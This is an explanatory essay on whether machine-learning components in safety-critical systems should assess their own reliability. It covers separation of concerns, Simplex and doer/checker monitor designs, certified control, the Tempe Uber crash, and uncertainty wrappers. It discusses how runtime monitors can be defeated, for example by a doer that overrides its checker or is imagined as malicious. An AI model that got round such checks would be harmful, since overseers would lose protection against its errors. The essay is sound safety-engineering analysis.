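# Should a machine-learning model assess its own reliability? Separation of concerns in safety-critical systems

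## Separation of concerns and the question it raises for learned components

Machine-learning models make mistakes, so a system that acts on a model's output needs some estimate of how likely that output is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes two ways to get one. The model can estimate the uncertainty of each of its own answers ("in-model" estimation), or an independent part of the system can do it ("outside-model" estimation). The paper describes the outside-model design as an application of separation of concerns, the software-engineering principle that different responsibilities belong in different parts of a system. Researchers have studied the in-model design more deeply than the outside-model design.

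Whether a model assesses its own reliability matters most in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, radiation therapy machines and emergency brakes, whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Engineers of these systems have long used monitors, which check while the system runs whether the rest of the system can rely on another part's output, and which may trigger a safe response if it can't. The monitored part is now often a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. Unlike most older parts, a learned component can also estimate the reliability of its own output. Such an estimate is called a self-assessment, and one that comes from anything other than the model is called an outside estimate.

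### Dijkstra and Parnas

The phrase "separation of concerns" probably comes from computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's *On the role of scientific thought* (1974), which offers it as advice on how to think. A programmer can study whether a program is correct one day, whether it is efficient another, and whether it is desirable a third. Studying all three at once gains nothing. Dijkstra conceded that the separation is never perfect but recommended it as the only technique he knew for the "effective ordering of one's thoughts".

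One of Dijkstra's examples applies directly to learned components. Making a thing that satisfies our needs is too large a job for one party, so Dijkstra has one party specify the properties the thing must have and another build a thing guaranteed to have them. The specification is the interface between the two. Without it, Dijkstra argued, nobody can tell whether the builders correctly built the wrong thing or left a bug in.

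In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how to divide a program into modules, and treated a module as a "responsibility assignment" rather than a stretch of code. Parnas compared two designs for a small indexing program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of the words in each line, and prints the results in alphabetical order. The first design follows the flowchart, with separate modules for input, rotation, sorting and output. In the second, each module hides a design decision from the others, such as how the lines are stored in memory. Changing the storage format later means rewriting every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas expected good modules to let separate groups work with little communication, and to let people change or study one part at a time.

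Dijkstra separates the questions a person asks about a program, and Parnas separates the decisions programmers make about it, but neither text is about monitoring. Parnas remarks that the two indexing programs could be identical once assembled into running code. That doesn't matter for an index, but a monitor has to be separate while the system runs. Their arguments give a good reason to have different teams build the detector and the monitor, and to keep each replaceable. They don't give a reason to expect a separate monitor's verdicts to be more accurate, which is an empirical question. In another note, Dijkstra also raised the question of how concerns combine again after they have been separated. This matters when a car's detector and monitor disagree, because the car still has to take one action.

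### What is different about learned components

Dijkstra's split needs a specification, and a learned component has none in the usual sense. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US committee of engineers and computer scientists, observes that a set of training examples takes the place of a written specification. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) similarly write in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the data encode the requirements. Engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot write the full specification, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. For example, nobody has managed to specify in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like.

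A monitor therefore has no stated rules for checking an output such as "there is a pedestrian at the left edge of this image". Parnas's storage module, by contrast, came with rules for calling it, and if another part of the program broke them, the module jumped to an error-handling routine.

Engineers can count a model's errors during testing because the images are labelled, but the car has no labels at run time. If it had another reliable way to find the right answer, it would hardly need the model. The model's errors can therefore go undetected. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes 100 runs of a neural network for perception in difficult scenarios. The network fell short of its safety requirement in 31 runs, and the system gave no internal indication of trouble in any of them. Neural networks produce confidence scores, but Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring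 of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn against using the raw scores to detect failures, because a network can be wrong with high confidence.

Learned components also make many errors. The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with a common expectation of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times as high. The comparison is loose, since one figure counts images in a benchmark and the other is a target for a whole system. The 97.0% may also overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because Ferreira and colleagues put the best ImageNet accuracy close to 91% when only the model's first guess counts. Deep learning has quickly cut the ImageNet error rate from 26% to under 3%, by the National Academies' count, but the remaining gap is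 still about seven orders of magnitude.

The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap, and that engineers must build a system more reliable than its learned parts. It named two ways to do this. Engineers can add fault detection and other safeguards, such as radar or lidar (ranging by laser) that still works when the camera fails, or they can find out whether the learned component can reliably quantify its own uncertainty, case by case. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), an article on the same report, describes a self-assessing car that signals high uncertainty, slows down and takes more pictures. The committee's two approaches are close to the choice that Gerber and colleagues describe, though the committee did not treat them as competing options.

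### A camera that detects pedestrians

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and published its full safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead, and ordinary software computes the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network that detects pedestrians. When the network finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules check whether the detection is plausible, for instance by rejecting a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

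The system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking", braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues judged both potentially fatal. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but cannot counteract a sudden full stop. The team's targets for the detector were 93% accuracy within 80 metres and at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres. These targets are for ideal conditions and allow far more than one error in a billion.

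A system's operational domain is the set of conditions engineers design it for. SMIRK's domain is limited to single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. Gerber and colleagues also studied pedestrian detection in simulation, but their domain was a German town in all kinds of weather, with pedestrians no more than 25 metres away. A pedestrian 60 metres away in the rain is outside both domains, so neither set of test results applies to that case.

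An out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data on which the model was trained, can occur well inside the operational domain. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reported night-time tests of three production cars with a pedestrian dummy. When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs, like those on road workers' outfits, two of the cars did not slow down, and the third avoided the dummy in every trial but one. IIHS says the cause is not clear. The clothing may have been unlike the training data, or the strips may have confounded the sensors.

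Dario and colleagues stress that a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on ordinary ones. They therefore distinguish between monitors that check the operational domain, monitors that look for unfamiliar data, and monitors that try to predict the model's errors. For example, a detector may miss an ordinarily dressed pedestrian 30 metres away in good light, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar data will have nothing to flag.

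A braking system most needs the uncertainty of each output, which Gerber and colleagues define as the probability that this particular output is wrong. Confidence is one minus the uncertainty, so 10% uncertainty is 90% confidence. An estimate is calibrated if it agrees with observed frequencies. For example, if a detector's confidence is calibrated, the detector should be right on 90% of the images for which its confidence is 90%.

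Calibration alone does not make confidence scores useful for finding errors. A detector that is wrong on 7% of images and reports 93% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help in deciding which images to distrust. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three correct detections have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct detection scores higher in five of the six possible correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5, as does the constant 93% confidence. AUROC does not measure calibration, so dividing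 every confidence from a calibrated detector by ten would leave it unchanged, even though the stated probabilities would be ten times too low.

A false alarm is an intervention by the monitor when the output was acceptable. Ghost braking, by contrast, is a mistake by the pedestrian detector that the monitor failed to stop. The effect of a false alarm depends on what the monitor does. SMIRK's anomaly detector can block a brake command but cannot start one, so a false alarm keeps the car from braking for a pedestrian whom the pedestrian detector had correctly found. If the monitor instead slows the car, a false alarm causes a needless slowdown. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ideal monitor as one that makes the system safer without making it less available, and intervenes only when it must.

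### Degrees of separation

"In-model" and "outside-model" suggest a clean division, but real designs spread out between the extremes. From least separate to most:

1. The same model, in the same pass or conversation. The pedestrian detector outputs a confidence with each detection, or a language model states its confidence straight after its answer. Ferreira and colleagues also count here networks trained from the start to abstain on some inputs.
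2. The same model in a fresh context. An engineer pastes a language model's answer into a new conversation and asks the model to grade it. The weights (the numbers that training has set) are the same, but the earlier conversation is gone. A camera detector has no conversation to leave behind, so this degree matters mainly for language models.
3. A separate reader of the model's internal states. A small classifier takes the values from the detector's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its computation, and predicts whether the detection is wrong. The classifier is a separate component, but it depends entirely on what the detector has computed.
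4. A different model on the same input. SMIRK's anomaly detector is a network of its own, which compresses the camera image and rebuilds it; a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. It shares no weights with the pedestrian detector. It does share the camera, so mud on the lens affects both.
5. A checker that is not learned and has its own sensors. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser finds.

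The order is rough because the degrees differ in several ways: whether the checker shares the model's weights, whether it shares the input, and whether it is learned. The uncertainty wrappers that Gerber and colleagues study fit somewhere between the last two degrees, since they learn from data but may use a rain sensor as well as the image. SMIRK combines several degrees in one car.

Greater separation also leaves a monitor with less information. The laser rule works for the robot because any obstacle is a reason to stop. On a road, as Ferreira and colleagues note, a laser alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be of little use. A monitor that receives only the camera image has the semantic detail, but its lack of access to the detector makes that detector's failures harder to anticipate.

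Three positions have emerged on whether a model should assess its own reliability. The first is that a simpler, separately built component should monitor the model at run time and be able to force a safe response. The second is that a separate component should estimate the model's uncertainty, because the information that shows when a model is likely to be wrong often does not help the model get the answer right. This position draws on *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018). The third is that the model should estimate its own uncertainty and the system should act on that estimate, because a model contains information about its answers that an outside observer cannot fully recover.

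## The case for a separate, simpler checker

Safety engineers were building safe systems around parts they could not verify long before machine learning. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, and an overdose can kill, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

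Engineers who favour a separate checker want to put a small, verifiable part around a learned component to stop it from doing harm, rather than try to prove that the component itself is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this the "dependability" perspective in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which engineers seek evidence about the learned component itself, and they think practice needs some of each.

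Testing alone cannot supply that evidence when failures must be very rare. An airliner must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after n hours of testing without a failure, there is only about a 50% chance of another n hours without one, so tests alone would have to run for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aviation avoids such long tests because engineers understand how conventional parts work. If that understanding makes them 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, then n failure-free hours support a forecast of about 10n more. Engineers have no comparable understanding of neural networks.

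A separate checker shrinks the part of the system that engineers have to understand. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) call this part the trusted base, meaning the code that safety depends on. Everything outside it can fail without causing harm. They cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose verification took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Easier proofs would help with a kernel, but not with a pedestrian detector, which has no written specification to prove it correct against.

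### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha set out the best-known form of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha's later account starts with the example of sorting a list. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified module lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the module reads through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong or the program exceeds a time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

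A car or an aircraft rarely allows such a check, because there may be no way to tell at run time whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check something easier, namely whether a simpler controller could still save the system after the command. Simplex has an advanced controller that may be too complex to verify, a verified baseline controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. In each control cycle:

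1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. If the baseline controller could recover from that state, the module lets the command through.
4. If recovery is in doubt, the module rejects the command and the baseline controller takes over.

The timing of the switch matters most. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the designer first identifies a safe region, the states in which nothing bad has happened. A smaller recovery region inside it contains the states from which the baseline controller can always keep the system safe. The decision module switches to the baseline controller at the edge of the recovery region, before the system leaves it.

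For example, suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its baseline controller only brakes, at 7.5 m/s². The car needs about 27 metres to stop. At 25 metres from the wall, it is still in the safe region because it has not hit anything, but it has left the recovery region and will crash. If the decision module acts every tenth of a second, it must switch to the baseline controller at 28 metres, because by the next cycle the car will be 26 metres away, too close to stop.

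While the car stays inside the recovery region, the decision module accepts the advanced controller's commands without checking whether they are sensible or comfortable. Simplex therefore keeps the car from hitting the wall but does not ensure that it reaches its destination.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can handle. The 777 is good evidence that the design works for control, but weaker evidence that it works for learned components, since neither controller is learned and the aircraft's instruments measure speed and height directly. In the wall example, the decision module also has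 to be given the wall's position.

### Doer and checker

In automated vehicles, engineers often call the complex part the doer and its monitor the checker. The doer plans the route and drives, while the checker blocks unsafe commands and starts a safe response. The simplest response is to brake to a halt, but *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that this can be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. The paper therefore gives its checker enough driving ability to pull over to the side of the road, which makes the checker harder to verify.

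The design saves work because only the checker has to meet the most demanding engineering standards. This holds only if a fault in the doer cannot disturb the checker, a condition safety engineers call freedom from interference. If both run on one computer, for instance, a doer that crashes or uses all the processor time may prevent the checker from braking soon enough. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways to isolate them: separate computers, separate groups of processor cores on one computer, or a hypervisor, software that divides one machine into several virtual ones.

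Separate hardware does not help if the designers let the doer override the checker. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) explain in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* why designers are tempted to do this. A simple checker has to be cautious, so it may require a wide margin around every obstacle and block the car from entering an alley only slightly wider than the car. The designers then allow the doer to classify the alley as safe and proceed. A faulty doer can then switch off the protection against its own faults, so the designers would have to build it to the same standard as the checker, which was the expense they wanted to avoid.

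A checker that relies on the doer's reports about its own health has a similar weakness. In a common scheme, the doer runs self-tests and sends a regular "heartbeat" signal, and the checker intervenes when the signal stops. Koopman and colleagues note that a timer may keep sending the heartbeat after large parts of the driving software have crashed. Even a doer that passes every self-test is at best operating as designed, and the design may be unsafe. These are reasons not to use self-assessment as the only safeguard, but they don't rule out a checker that uses the doer's confidence as one input among several, provided that high confidence can never cancel an intervention.

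Koopman and colleagues propose a thought experiment for finding such weaknesses, in which engineers assume that the doer is malicious, knows every detail of the design, and tries to do as much harm as it can. If it could cause an accident, the doer is relevant to safety, and engineers must either build it to a high standard or produce strong evidence that an accident is unlikely. The test is useful for a learned component, even though the component isn't malicious, because nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong.

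A checker that covers only some dangers also fails the test. One that enforces a speed limit but ignores obstacles leaves the doer fully responsible for avoiding them. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, apply a comparable standard to run-time assurance, the aviation industry's name for this family of designs. At the highest level of criticality, the monitor must detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and no such failure may cause the monitor to fail. They think isolation could meet the second requirement, but find it unclear whether anyone can meet the first.

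### What a checker could save in testing

A simple product expresses what a checker promises:

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − monitor coverage)

A dangerous situation is one in which the doer would cause an accident if nothing intervened. Monitor coverage is the share of dangerous situations that the monitor catches in time. If the doer gets into one dangerous situation per 10,000 km and monitor coverage is 99%, there is one accident per million km.

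To show that accident rate directly with 95% confidence, a team would have to drive about 3 million km without an accident. Jackson and colleagues quote a similar calculation for deaths. Human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, and showing that automated cars have a lower fatality rate would take 275 million miles without a fatality. Any later change to the code invalidates the evidence.

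The product rule lets the team test each factor separately. Driving about 30,000 km without a dangerous situation would support the doer's figure with 95% confidence, and catching about 300 dangerous situations in a row would support the monitor's 99% coverage with the same confidence. A car that meets one dangerous situation per 10,000 km needs 3 million km to meet 300 of them, so the team reduces the driving only if it can establish the monitor's coverage without waiting for them on the road.

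Engineers can test a checker by staging dangerous situations on a test track or in a simulator, which works to the extent that those situations resemble the ones the system it checks really gets into. They can also try to prove that the checker catches every situation of a certain kind. Such a proof is realistic only for a simple checker, and this is the strongest reason to keep the checker simple.

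The rule also treats coverage as fixed, but coverage depends on the doer as well as the monitor, because the doer's mistakes determine which situations the monitor has to catch. Suppose that retraining reduces dangerous situations to one per 100,000 km. With 99% coverage, the rule predicts one accident per 10 million km. But if retraining removed only situations that the monitor would have caught anyway, the monitor now catches only nine out of ten, and the accident rate stays at one per million km. A team therefore cannot assume that an old coverage figure holds for a new model. A proved guarantee, by contrast, holds for any doer as long as its stated conditions are met.

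The formula also omits accidents that the monitor itself causes. If a false alarm makes the car brake hard on a clear road and the car behind hits it, the true accident rate is higher than the product.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while a television show streamed on her phone. It also blamed Uber's safety culture, including inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Uber's system switched off the car's own emergency braking, so the operator was effectively the car's only monitor.

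NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence of what the driving software perceived. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between not moving and the left lane |
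| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. The design also didn't allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

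With 1.2 seconds left, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking or steering harder than its design permitted. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concern about false alarms. After that second, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a checker that relied on its self-diagnosis would have received no signal to act.

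The car was a Volvo that came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and that the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. After the crash Uber solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing priority rules with Volvo, and it left Volvo's braking on during automated driving. NTSB found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

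It is less certain that Volvo's braking would have saved the woman. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, said it would have prevented or mitigated the crash (Claims Journal, 2018). But production braking systems also fail to detect some pedestrians at night, as IIHS later found when it tested them with a dummy wearing reflective strips.

Uber ran its own simulation, feeding the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. The simulation tested an improved doer on a case its developers already knew, so it provides little evidence about the value of an independent checker.

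### When the checker has to perceive

In Tempe, the car's brakes were working, but its software misinterpreted the sensor data. The main objection to a simple checker concerns this kind of failure. In a standard Simplex design, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the baseline controller and the decision module both rely on the perception system for information about what is around the car. If it misses a pedestrian, they do too. Engineers could give the monitor its own perception, but it would then face the original problem of determining whether a pedestrian is there. Fenn and colleagues describe a similar circularity, in which engineers need assured perception to assure perception.

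Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor should be verifiable, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents across a wide range of conditions, but that a conventional monitor cannot do all three. For example, a lidar monitor that brakes when 10% of the laser points are too close will miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle, but falling snow would then trigger the brakes. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles would solve this, but it would make the monitor too complex to verify.

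Sometimes a different sensor avoids the problem. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer along a runway. The network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three monitors estimate the same distance from GPS, inertial sensors and conventional edge detection in images, and they can slow or halt the aircraft. In one simulation, the team deliberately used a network trained only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The method works because GPS can locate an aircraft without recognising anything, but it can't locate a pedestrian. Cofer also lists as a potential problem that it may not be possible to make monitors simpler than the learned component.

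#### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose a more general answer, called certified control. It relies on the fact that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as in Sha's example of the sorted list. The main controller must give the monitor a certificate containing its proposed action and sensor readings showing that the action is safe. The monitor only checks the certificate and does not interpret the scene. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot invent any.

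Their main example is a certificate for driving straight ahead in snow. A laser point that comes back from 40 metres away is physical evidence that nothing blocked that line for 40 metres. Enough such points, spread closely over the lane, show that the lane is clear. The controller filters out the points that it takes to be snowflakes, arranges the rest in rows and sends them to the monitor, which makes three checks:

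- **Distance:** no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from bottom to top.
- **Density:** no gap between neighbouring points or rows exceeds a set maximum.

If all three hold, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. Suppose the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes the laser points from it. The branch also blocked the laser from reaching anything behind it, so this leaves a hole, the density check fails, and the monitor rejects the certificate. The controller can still make a clear road look blocked, but it can't hide a large enough object.

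The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was in the way, and rejected them when the team altered the controller to filter out the cables. The monitor has 32 lines of code, which the team proved by hand to meet their specification. The controller has 2,162 lines, although 2,064 of these are in two general-purpose libraries. Far less code therefore has to be trusted, but the experiment falls far short of showing that the scheme works at motorway speed.

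The evidence can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, because both leave the same hole, so the car may stop for a bag. A tall but very thin object can fit between the points. A bug in the controller may produce a bad certificate on a clear road and cause a needless intervention. The scheme also needs a controller that can produce concrete evidence for its actions, and a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not produce any.

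#### Obstacles without names

Bansal and colleagues, including Lui Sha, designed a checker that does perception, but its task is easier than the doer's. To avoid a collision, a car has to detect an obstacle but not necessarily identify it. The checker therefore uses a conventional geometric algorithm to group laser points into obstacles, and does not classify them. If the doer's neural networks have missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the checker brakes.

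An earlier analysis by the same team shows when this algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle. For the lidar in their simulator, an obstacle of height y metres at a distance of x metres is always detected if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

The back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, meets this condition up to about 21 metres away. Braking at 7.5 m/s², with small allowances for delay and error, the approaching car can stop within that distance from 17.7 m/s, or about 64 km/h, so the guarantee holds only up to that speed. Lower obstacles reduce this speed limit because the guarantee begins closer to the car. Bad weather also reduces it, to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. Detecting very narrow objects, or any object within 6.7 metres, requires other sensors.

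In simulation, the team made the doer fail to detect a stationary vehicle ahead, at various starting speeds and distances. Below the speed limit, the checker did as well as a car that braked from the first moment. But the doer and checker ran on the same machine, so the simulation did not test their isolation.

The thought experiment about a malicious doer also exposes a gap in the checker. If the doer has detected the obstacle, the checker releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues chose this design because their checker cannot plan a path, and hitting a deer may be better than swerving into traffic or braking in front of other cars. But a doer that reported every obstacle correctly and drove into one anyway would pass the check, so the doer is still relevant to safety.

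There are therefore simple checks for the narrow question of whether a solid object is in the lane within stopping distance, but using them means driving more slowly and sometimes braking needlessly. In the Tempe crash, the woman entered the car's path about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away, based on the NTSB's speed figures. Local police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. A check of the lane ahead could have narrowly prevented the crash if the brakes had reached full force within about a third of a second. Later braking would still have reduced the impact speed.

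An attentive driver would have had more time, because a person can predict that someone walking across the next lane will probably keep walking. Neither the lidar certificate nor the obstacle check makes such predictions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, and suggest guarding those with simpler ones, down to a layer that engineers can verify conventionally. The guards above that layer are learned components, and the system needs some estimate of how often they are wrong.

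## The case for estimating uncertainty outside the model

Testing gives a pedestrian detector an average error rate, but a car needs an estimate of how likely the detector is to be wrong about the current image. If the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred on a clear morning and one in five in heavy rain, the average overstates the risk on the clear morning and understates it in the rain. Since 2018, researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, have developed a separate component that makes this estimate case by case, and they name separation of concerns as the principle behind it. The component estimates from the circumstances how often outputs like the current one are wrong, whereas the checkers in a Simplex design judge whether an action is safe.

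### The argument from different inputs

The main argument for estimating uncertainty outside the model is that the signs of a likely error often do not help the model get the answer right. Michael Kläs of IESE makes this argument in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, using image resolution as an example. Knowing that an image has low resolution does not help a model recognise the object in it, but it is a good reason to trust the answer less. The same is true of a rain sensor's reading or a measurement of dirt on the lens.

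Kläs adds that many training methods discard this kind of information, because inputs that don't improve the answers make a model more likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. Once training has discarded the resolution, the model can't use it to estimate its own uncertainty. A model trained for both jobs may therefore estimate its uncertainty badly. Its estimates may also be overconfident if they are based on the training data, which the model fits better than new cases.

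Neither problem strictly requires a separate component. Kläs suggests that engineers could train one model on both objectives. They can correct overconfidence by comparing the model's scores with its results on fresh data. The whitepaper includes no experiment measuring how much information about its own errors a model loses in training. Still, the argument gives designers a reason to look for signs of error beyond the model's own inputs, whichever component makes the estimate.

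### Three sources of uncertainty

The IESE group divides uncertainty into three layers, according to what engineers can do about each.

Model fit is the uncertainty that remains when the input is good and the model is working in the conditions it was built for, and ordinary testing measures it. For example, a detector has a model fit problem if it misses a plainly visible pedestrian at noon on a road like those in its test data.

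Rain, darkness, motion blur and dirty lenses reduce input quality, which adds uncertainty. This uncertainty can change from one image to the next, so an average error rate doesn't show it.

Scope compliance concerns whether the model is still inside its operational domain, which Kläs calls its intended scope. Kläs gives the example of a model tested on German traffic signs and then used in the United States. A model can also leave its scope even within Germany, because the country introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone.

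### Building an uncertainty wrapper

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposes a component based on this division, called an uncertainty wrapper, which treats the model as a black box. Its builders need the model's outputs and labelled cases that show which outputs were correct, but not the model's weights. For a pedestrian detector designed for a German town, they would proceed as follows.

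They begin with the quality factors, the conditions inside the intended scope that might cause errors, and decide how to measure each one. Gerber and colleagues mention that rain could be measured with a rain sensor or with a neural network trained to recognise it in the image. Some factors are harder to measure on the road than in a study. Gerber and colleagues used the pedestrian's distance, which their simulator supplied, but a car whose detector has missed the pedestrian would have to get it from another sensor, such as radar.

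Next, they run the detector on labelled images and record each image's quality factors and whether the detector was right. An algorithm uses these records to grow a decision tree, a sequence of questions such as "Is it raining?" and "Is the pedestrian more than 15 metres away?" At each step, the algorithm picks the question that best separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. The tree sorts every image into a leaf with others taken in similar conditions. A safety engineer can read the questions and object to any that make no sense.

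The third step is calibration. The error rates in the leaves come from the data that shaped the tree, so the builders recount the errors on fresh images. The wrapper then reports an upper bound on each leaf's error rate instead of the rate itself, to allow for luck in the sample. A small invented tree might look like this:

| Leaf | Calibration images | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
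|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, up to 15 m | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Dry, over 15 m | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1.7% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 6.3% |

A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the car has left the intended scope. It may compare GPS coordinates with a map. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes a statistical alternative that measures how far a batch of inputs lies from the training data and uses a fitted curve to convert that distance into an expected loss of performance.

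Finally, the wrapper combines the two estimates. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, that the model is never right there. An output can then be correct only if the car is inside the scope and the model is right, which gives

uncertainty = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − q)

where s is the probability of being outside the scope and q is the bound from the leaf. On a dry road with a pedestrian nearby, q is 0.3%. If the scope check puts s at 1%, the combined uncertainty is 1 − 0.99 × 0.997, or about 1.3%. Most of that comes from the scope check, which is also the part with the least data behind it.

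### What a dependable estimate guarantees

The IESE group calls an uncertainty estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a stated level of confidence. The bound for the first leaf is simple to derive. If the detector's true error rate in that leaf were u, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent images would be (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of u at which this chance falls to 5%:

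u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 images, u is about 0.3%. If the true error rate were higher, a sample with no errors would turn up less than 5% of the time.

By the same formula, bounding the error rate at one in a million requires about 3 million images without a single error for each leaf that needs that bound. Gerber and colleagues calibrated their wrapper on 402,040 simulated images. Even if all of them had fallen into one leaf and the detector had made no mistakes, the 95% bound would have been about seven in a million.

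A tree with more questions describes the situation more precisely, but each leaf then has fewer images and a looser bound. More leaves also mean more chances for a bound to be wrong. With 100 leaves, 95% confidence allows about five bounds to be too low. Gerber and colleagues therefore used 99.99% confidence, at which 1,000 images without an error show only that the error rate is below 0.9%.

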